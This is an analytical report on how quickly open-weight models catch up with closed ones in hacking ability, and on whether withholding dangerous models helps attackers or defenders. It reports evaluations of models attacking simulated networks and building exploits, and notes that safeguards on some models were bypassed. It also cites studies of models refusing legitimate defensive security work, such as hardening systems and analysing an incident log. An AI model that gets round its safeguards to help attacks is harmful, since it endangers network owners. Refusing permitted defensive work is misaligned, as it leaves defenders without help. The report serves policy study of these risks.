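AISI also had the models carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks without help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step route through them, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't one of the strongest hacking models of its time. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which probably lagged further behind on long attacks.

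AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That many tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

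AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few networks. Nobody was defending those networks, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against applying the results to skills other than hacking. The results also don't show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

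### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

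The main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The score depends on how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target. The American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 for none.

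On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed every step in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once someone has given it a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on the company's hardest set.

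The two institutes call their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure full ability. An ordinary customer would have faced those safeguards, whereas K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller for a criminal than the scores suggest.

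### How a short lag can be a wide gap

AISI's first study measured how long open models take to match closed ones, while the joint evaluation measured how far K3's capabilities were behind those of the newest models. Both results can be right, because a lag of a few months makes a large difference in capability when the leading models are improving quickly.

One way to measure the gap between leading models and those behind them is to compare the length of task, in human working time, that each can complete reliably. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, the leaders can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as models four months behind can, and 2.8 times as long as models seven months behind can (2^(*L*/4.7) times for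 a lag of *L* months).

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before that jump, while the joint evaluation compared K3 with models released after it. The most serious ExploitBench result also makes the gap look wider because it is all or nothing, so a model can complete most of the steps towards an attack and still get no credit for the last one.

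### GLM-5.3 and later measurements

A lag of four to seven months implied that an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has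 Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 never succeeded.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to require safety tests for open models, so it has reasons to emphasise the danger. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The Stimson Center essay had predicted an open version of Mythos within a year, and on these tests it took less than five months.

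By then the leading models had improved further. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That is a larger gap than CAISI estimates.

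Estimates for general ability are similar. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's technology chief has called its report partly advocacy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

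| Source of the estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
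| Mozilla, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Best open models | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |

The lag may be longer than public tests suggest, because a developer can train a model on problems like those in the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on a private programming test that it couldn't have seen in training.

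### No comparable figure for biology

There appears to be no public measurement of how far open models lag in dangerous biology. AISI's study covers only hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But the test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could score well.

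Open models scored similarly on OpenAI's biology questions in 2025, but that doesn't show how they compared with the best closed models. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, though Active Site's trial used only closed models. People who argue that rivals will soon have any dangerous capability therefore have good evidence for hacking, but they can't apply the figure of four to seven months to pathogens.

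### Chips

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a leading model, and American export controls limit how many China can buy. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, from April 2026, says the United States has about a tenfold advantage in computing power, which gives it a lead of about seven months.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a leading model but Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make about 750,000 in 2026 for all of China's AI companies, so Liang's order would have taken more than a quarter of them. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. His account is somewhat more credible because it was bad news for his own investors, though he may have had a motive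 to blame a supplier.

An Epoch AI estimate from November 2026 also suggests that China is well behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares only two sites, not the countries' total capacity.

Companies can get around the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi on advanced Nvidia chips either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. The US Congress is considering one bill to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power and another to require chips to report their location. Either bill might lengthen the lag but would not affect models whose weights are already public.

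### Copying and a rival's own skill

Distillation can make up for some of the missing chips. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of distillation, which Alibaba denies.

If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, as alleged, that could explain why K3 was much better at general work than at hacking. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Anthropic released Fable only in June and soon had to withdraw it for a time, so Moonshot would have had just a few weeks to collect its outputs. Transformer says nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

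Nathan Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, is more sceptical. He calls the campaign against distillation regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to use government rules against competitors. He says Anthropic has published little technical evidence, and that a company with such a dangerous model ought to be able to secure access to it. That demand is fair but hard to meet, because the answers a company sells to honest customers are also useful for training a rival. New ways to copy models also keep appearing. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in an OpenAI service that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, says the flaw could have made distillation cheaper.

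Rivals also improve on their own. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company attributes all the gains to further training, in which the model practised on artificial tasks. If so, a developer can add a dangerous skill quickly without the enormous number of chips needed to train a new base model. Published research also helps, because a developer can read about a method instead of discovering it.

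Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. A company that relied on copying the leading models would probably slow down before then, because it would have less left to copy as the gap narrowed, but one with enough skill and chips of its own could overtake the leader.

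### Downloadable weights and usable models

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own hardware that can run it. The model takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up has at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that other software needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and more for a busy service. A criminal group with a few users could use the smaller set-up, which is still far more powerful than an ordinary computer.

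People with less hardware have to use weaker models. On a widely used index of AI ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The usual figure of four months therefore understates how far behind these users are, because it compares models regardless of the hardware they need.

A group doesn't have to own the hardware, though. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on cloud servers. It used a compressed version that needs about half the memory and found no significant loss of quality. Many companies also host open models and charge by the token, so their customers need no special hardware. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used in August had open weights. But hosts can monitor their customers, and someone who wants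 a private copy without safeguards still has to rent or own enough chips.

Smaller versions of a model weaken the barrier further. Anthropic's testers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws. According to Kumari, it combined them into a working attack after eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. The testers were experts and told it which flaws to use, so a beginner might not have succeeded. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more demanding experiment, in which the full GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in Firefox from published repairs that hadn't yet reached users, then built an attack for about $1,000 of computing.

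The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026. Lambert thought a model the size of Mythos would cost $10,000 a day to run. If the cost of that level of ability fell at Epoch's rate, it would be about $770 a day after one year and $60 after two. The cost of hacking ability may fall at a different rate, but the cost of hardware is better seen as a delay than as a permanent obstacle.

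### What the lag means for withholding

These figures make it hard to justify withholding a hacking capability permanently, because other people will probably be able to download a similar one within months. Defenders still have some time to prepare. Those with early access to Mythos Preview had almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights became public, and a developer planning a limited release should expect about that long.

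The figures also show that, for hacking skills, preventing theft gains a developer only months, and the developer has to protect each new model in the same way. Security is still worthwhile because the newest model always has no substitute yet. In biology, where nobody has measured the lag, a stolen model might have no open substitute for much longer.

GLM-5.3 also provides early evidence of what happens when a freely available substitute is released. More than a month after the weights came out, Lambert argued that little had changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Disclosures of serious software flaws then rose sharply in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view that attacks would accelerate without becoming a new kind of disaster, but he was nervous about it and no longer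 thought "fine" was quite the right word. The UK's cyber agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks starting in September, just after the release, but the attackers also used resold access to closed models, so GLM-5.3 may explain only part of the increase.

If rivals catch up by copying the leader, a short lag is weaker support for the argument that they would build the same capabilities anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs 12 months to match a capability by itself but only five if it can train on the leader's outputs. Researchers would measure a lag of five months for models the leader sold to the public, but if the leader kept its next model private, the rival would need 12. Selling the model would have sped up the rival by seven months, so the leader couldn't claim that the rival would have caught up that soon anyway.

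GLM-5.3 suggests that keeping a model private may not slow rivals much. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, yet Z.ai came close to matching it within five months. The public could buy access to GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking. Transformer reports that AISI's experts found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, though OpenAI says it fixed the problem. Z.ai could therefore have learned from GPT-5.5 even while Anthropic withheld its own model. In that case, Anthropic's decision would have slowed Z.ai only if the other leading developers had withheld their models too.

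## Who is delayed when a capability is withheld

Withholding a model delays some people much longer than others. A criminal group might steal a copy or buy stolen access, while a hospital's security team has to wait until somebody offers the capability legally. If attackers usually find a substitute sooner, withholding the model could leave defenders worse off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when restriction gives attackers a head start and when publishing would do more good than harm.

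### Three groups and four policies

The model divides people into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for a substitute if they can't get the original. Opportunistic attackers lack the means to do that and use whatever is cheap and easy to find. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software and protect networks.

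A developer that already has a dangerous model chooses one of four policies: keep access controlled, give defenders access first and later publish the weights with safeguards, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal safeguards.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will strip the safeguards from any published model. In the baseline, the safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they also make the model 13% less useful for defence.

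### Why the routes to a substitute add up

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at an acquisition rate of λ_S, and defenders at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or six months for a group with a rate of 2 per year. The chance that a group is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

A group can try several routes at once and needs only one to work. If building a model succeeds at rate λ₁ and theft succeeds at rate λ₂, the chance that neither has worked by time *t* is e^(−λ₁*t*) × e^(−λ₂*t*) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)*t*). The two routes together are equivalent to a single route with rate λ₁+λ₂, and the rates of any further routes add in the same way.

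Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group's yearly rates of acquiring a capability are 0.1 by building its own model, 0.1 by theft, 0.3 by distillation and 0.5 by buying access. The total is 1.0, so the group waits a year on average. Perfect security at the developer would eliminate theft, which would cut the total to 0.9 and lengthen the average wait by only about six weeks. Security would matter far more against a group that had no other quick route.

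The rates add only if the routes are independent and each rate stays constant. Neither assumption fits a rival's open release well, because everyone can download the weights on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes such shared events, which is a serious limitation because open releases are the best-documented way for a capability to spread. An open release gives neither side a head start in getting the weights, although one side may put them to use faster.

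The substitute also has to be good enough for a particular job. A model that finds software flaws as well as the original may still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

### Which side has access for longer

To compare the two sides, Commey adds up the time each would have the capability under controlled access, giving less weight to later years. The baseline discount rate, ρ, is 0.35 per year, so access a year from now counts about 30% less than access today. A group that has the model from the start gets 1/ρ, or about 2.9 discounted years. A group that finds a substitute at time *T* gets e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible waiting times gives:

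discounted access = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises with λ. It is zero for a group that never finds a substitute and close to one for a group that finds one almost immediately. Adversaries therefore have more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

In Commey's baseline, adversaries gain access at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a difference of roughly two months. The access rates are illustrative, not estimates from data.

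The model also gives an estimate of who would gain most from publication. Publication gives a group something new if it would otherwise still have no substitute after a year. At the baseline rates, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders, and close to 100% for opportunists, who have almost no other route. Withholding therefore delays opportunistic attackers most, which counts in its favour even when it barely slows a state.

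Publishing a model can also help adversaries more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ_D = 1.5) and adversaries find them slowly (λ_S = 0.2), publishing adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders over a year. Adversaries can gain more even when they find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

### When release beats control

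Commey also calculates how quickly adversaries must find substitutes for release to do better than controlled access. Let *H* be the extra harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Controlled access prevents only the part of this harm that they would have done before finding a substitute, which is *H* × ρ/(λ_S + ρ).

Let *G* be the net value of everything else that changes with release. It includes the benefits to ordinary users and the extra help for defenders, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. In the simplest version of the model, release does better when *G* is greater than the harm that control prevents:

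*G* > *H* × ρ/(λ_S + ρ)

If *G* is positive but smaller than *H*, this rearranges to a threshold for the adversaries' rate:

λ_S > ρ × (*H*/*G* − 1)

If *G* is 40% of *H* and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is about 0.53 per year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within 1.9 years on average. If *G* is only 10% of *H*, release is better only if they would find one in less than four months on average. If *G* is zero or negative, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute.

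Neither result shows that a developer should publish. The comparison of access times leaves out opportunists and what people do with the model. The threshold includes them, but a developer can't calculate it without estimating *G* and *H*, which are the main points of disagreement. In Commey's baseline, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, yet immediate release isn't the best policy.

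The same is true in the extreme case, where a hostile state already has an equally good model. Withholding the capability can't take that model away, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. But publishing it could still help thousands of opportunists who have nothing similar, so the developer would have to weigh their misuse against the defenders' gain.

### Whether defenders finish in time

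A defender-first window protects people only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place and τ is the length of the window in years, the chance that they finish in time is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

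In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts a year. The defenders succeed only about 11% of the time. Keeping the window open indefinitely would barely help, because their chance of success can't exceed one in nine.

Defenders' prospects are better with figures closer to recent experience in hacking. If adversaries need an average of 5.5 months, the midpoint of AISI's estimate of how far open models lag, λ_S is about 2.18. With Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5, an average of 4.8 months, and a six-month window, defenders have about a 48% chance of finishing in time. An unlimited window would raise this only to 53%, but doubling the speed of deployment instead would raise it to 68%. A developer with money to spend on a limited release should therefore probably help defenders install repairs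 before it pays for a longer delay.

The lag between release dates only approximates the time adversaries need to find a substitute. A criminal with a stolen key can use a closed model as soon as it launches, while another may need months after an open release to find enough hardware. The formula also assumes a constant rate, which gives adversaries a 17% chance of finding a substitute in the first month. If they always needed exactly 5.5 months, the defenders' chance would be 68% instead of 48%. A fixed delay probably fits open releases better than a constant rate does, but a theft could happen on any day.

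The formula also covers just one typical deployment. It doesn't show how many of the people at risk are protected by the organisations that got early access.

### Which policy wins

Commey then assigns a value to every input and scores the four policies by benefit minus harm. In the baseline, a defender-first window scores best at −1.07, just ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46, and open weights with minimal safeguards −1.96. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation. A window this long can be worthwhile even if adversaries find a substitute sooner, because it also delays opportunists and the point after which nobody can recall the weights.

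Because the baseline values are illustrative, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. Some wins were very narrow, including 118 of the window's 642, which were by less than 0.01.

The shares depend heavily on how widely the inputs can vary. The table groups the window with immediate safeguarded release because both policies end with the developer publishing safeguarded weights.

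| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards, either immediately or after a window | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal safeguards | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These figures depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are more useful for seeing which inputs matter than as probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access wins 25.3% of the time when adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they are fastest. The range is wider for opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% when it is lowest to 38.2% when it is highest. In this model, the number of amateurs whom release would help matters more than how quickly a state or a serious criminal group catches up.

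The results also depend heavily on the assumed benefits of openness. In the baseline, the general benefits of safeguarded release exceed those of controlled access by 0.26 a year, or about 0.74 after discounting. The loss from being unable to recall the weights is 0.38, about half as much. That ratio may be reasonable for a model that is mainly good at programming. For one that could help somebody start a pandemic, the loss from an irreversible release might be many times greater, but even Commey's wide ranges stop at 0.90 for safeguarded weights. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about the most dangerous capabilities.

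### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need in order to use the model for a real decision, and nobody has measured them:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How much time and money different defenders need to get one they can legally use.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into working protection.
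4. How many attackers would act only if the model were easy to get, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much protection a larger number of defenders adds, and whether the same capability does more for attack or for defence.
6. How often a developer's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own machines.

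There is now partial evidence on several of these, nearly all of it from computer security.

### When safeguards block the defenders

The sixth problem arose in July 2026, when Fable's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack and the company switched to GLM-5.2. Staff were trying to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards blocked this material because it contained real attack commands and malicious code. Anthropic's Opus also refused a large part of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

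Hugging Face staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

This is a clear example of open weights helping a defender. Withholding GLM-5.2 wouldn't have delayed the attackers, because they were OpenAI's own agents. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, and most hospitals and water companies couldn't have done the same. The other remedy is to approve defenders in advance. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders after the attack. As Commey points out, nobody compared GLM-5.2 with a hosted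 model on the same log or measured how much the refusals delayed the defenders.

An older study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,390 requests from an American competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. These figures count vague or evasive answers as refusals. The models refused more often when students said they had permission to do the work, perhaps because people trying to misuse a model say the same thing.

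The study tested models from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the finding about permission supports checking customers in advance.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Early access helped at least some defenders find flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied large American technology companies that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Their disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology companies without access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

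The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure didn't change, but their share of all disclosed flaws fell by about two thirds because companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. The lower share doesn't by itself show that safety improved. Some repairs to those flaws may have prevented later attacks, which a count of known attacks can't show. Chinese and Russian companies may also differ from American ones in ways that affect the comparison.

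Mosk's results also provide evidence on whether more defenders add more protection. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, reported about half as many in the code of companies with access. They stayed in the business and reported more flaws in other companies' code instead. Early access for a few large companies may therefore have helped some companies without it, although Mosk concludes that it widened the gap in security between companies in different countries.

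The record for repairs is much worse outside the largest companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity at the security company VulnCheck. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 possible flaws. Garrity counted 5,276 of these in its public register as real and distinct. Only 217 of those, about 4%, were publicly marked as fixed after seven months. At Commey's baseline rate, about 77% of deployments would finish in that time.

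The comparison is rough, because Anthropic reported many of the flaws recently and some repairs may be missing from the register. Mosk and Garrity were also looking at technology giants, which have paid staff to repair their own code, while many of the flaws in the register belong to open-source projects with small or volunteer teams. False reports also take time away from repairing real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't security flaws.

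Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw is, and anyone who hasn't installed the repair is still exposed. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that, according to Google, an AI agent found one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public, and thinks attackers may be using AI to study the repairs. But attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so defenders who prioritize well can leave most repairs until later.

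Two other mathematical models support paying attention to the slowest step. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that defenders' security is limited by the slower of two tasks, discovering flaws and patching them, so speeding up the other may achieve little. Giving both sides faster AI doesn't necessarily keep them balanced. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues argue that defenders gain less than attackers from the same improvement in AI, because defenders have to build and test a patch while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Giving defenders the model first was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the cases they simulated. They used language models to estimate the inputs, though, so the percentages are no more reliable than Commey's.

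### Gold Eagle

In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle to try to speed up one of the slow steps. Government agencies and companies share reports of software flaws through this clearinghouse. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks reports and removes duplicates before valid ones go to the system that the country's cybersecurity agency already uses to coordinate repairs.

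This could save defenders a good deal of time. More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's register were duplicates, and the company says that a shortage of people to check its findings is holding it back. But according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. Participation is also voluntary. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. The White House announcement gave no figures for how many flaws companies had repaired or how quickly, so there is no evidence yet that Gold Eagle has helped defenders repair flaws faster.

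### Defenders who lose access, and defenders who can't use it

A restriction aimed at adversaries can cut off defenders immediately. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when the US government limited foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. Their contracts gave them no remedy. The paper recommends that allied countries negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve.

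They also think that the danger for these countries lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An organisation that doesn't install the patches it already has won't gain much from a model that finds more flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about organisations with few resources. Predictions that AI will favour defence assume that companies will invest in it, and any attacker who invests has the advantage over a company that doesn't.

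Even willing defenders can be slow to adopt AI. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which makes them hard to use in critical sectors where a mistake could cut off the power. Attackers can put up with an unreliable tool and try again, so defenders could get a model on the same day as attackers and still start using it months later. In Commey's calculations, immediate safeguarded release beats a defender-first window only if defenders put the published model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

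### Software and biology

Software can be defended quickly when a company runs the service itself, because repairing a flaw on its own servers protects every customer at once. Repairs take longer when thousands of organisations have to install them, and old hospital equipment may never get them. A model that finds a flaw can often help write the patch, so early access helps defenders.

Amodei worries that biology will strongly favour attackers. In his July statement for Anthropic, he suggests that capable models could help people use widely available materials to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and about 300,000 Americans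 had died by then.

If biological defenders need two years on average, and the other figures stay as in the hacking example, with adversaries needing 5.5 months to get a substitute and a window of six months, Commey's formula gives defenders a 14% chance of finishing in time, down from 48%. If adversaries needed ten years on average, defenders would still have only a 22% chance with a six-month window, but a 79% chance with a five-year window. These biological figures are all invented, and nobody has measured how long a substitute would take. But if substitutes are slow to appear, slow defence is a reason to restrict a model for years, because a short head start would achieve little.

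Early access is also less useful to people defending against biological attacks. A software company can search its own code and repair what it finds, but doctors can't vaccinate people in advance against every pathogen someone might design. Much of the preparation that would help, such as monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling masks and building vaccine factories, doesn't require a model that can design a pathogen. Withholding such a model would therefore probably hurt defenders less than withholding one that finds software flaws, although medical researchers could still lose a useful tool.

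Some biological defences can be deployed quickly. Patching screening software to help it catch AI-designed proteins was much faster than vaccinating a population, because only the companies that sell synthetic DNA had to install the patch.

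## Whether holding back costs the lead over rivals

A developer that withholds a capability may lose ground to its rivals. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. The claim also suits Anthropic, because it makes the company's caution look like a sacrifice.

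A lead in sales is different from a lead in capability, and people who fear a hostile state worry mostly about capability. A developer that finishes a model and doesn't sell it loses customers, but it still has the model and can use it to build the next one. If it instead delays building the model, it falls behind in capability too.

### The race as a game

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the decision whether to race as a game between two players, such as the United States and China. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of thinking. A player races if its main aim is to develop AGI first, even if that means sacrificing some safety. Supporters of racing believe that whoever first controls AGI could dominate everyone else.

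In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the leader and the second is its value to the rival. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the leader gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the leader gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore best whatever the rival does, and the rival can reason the same way. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

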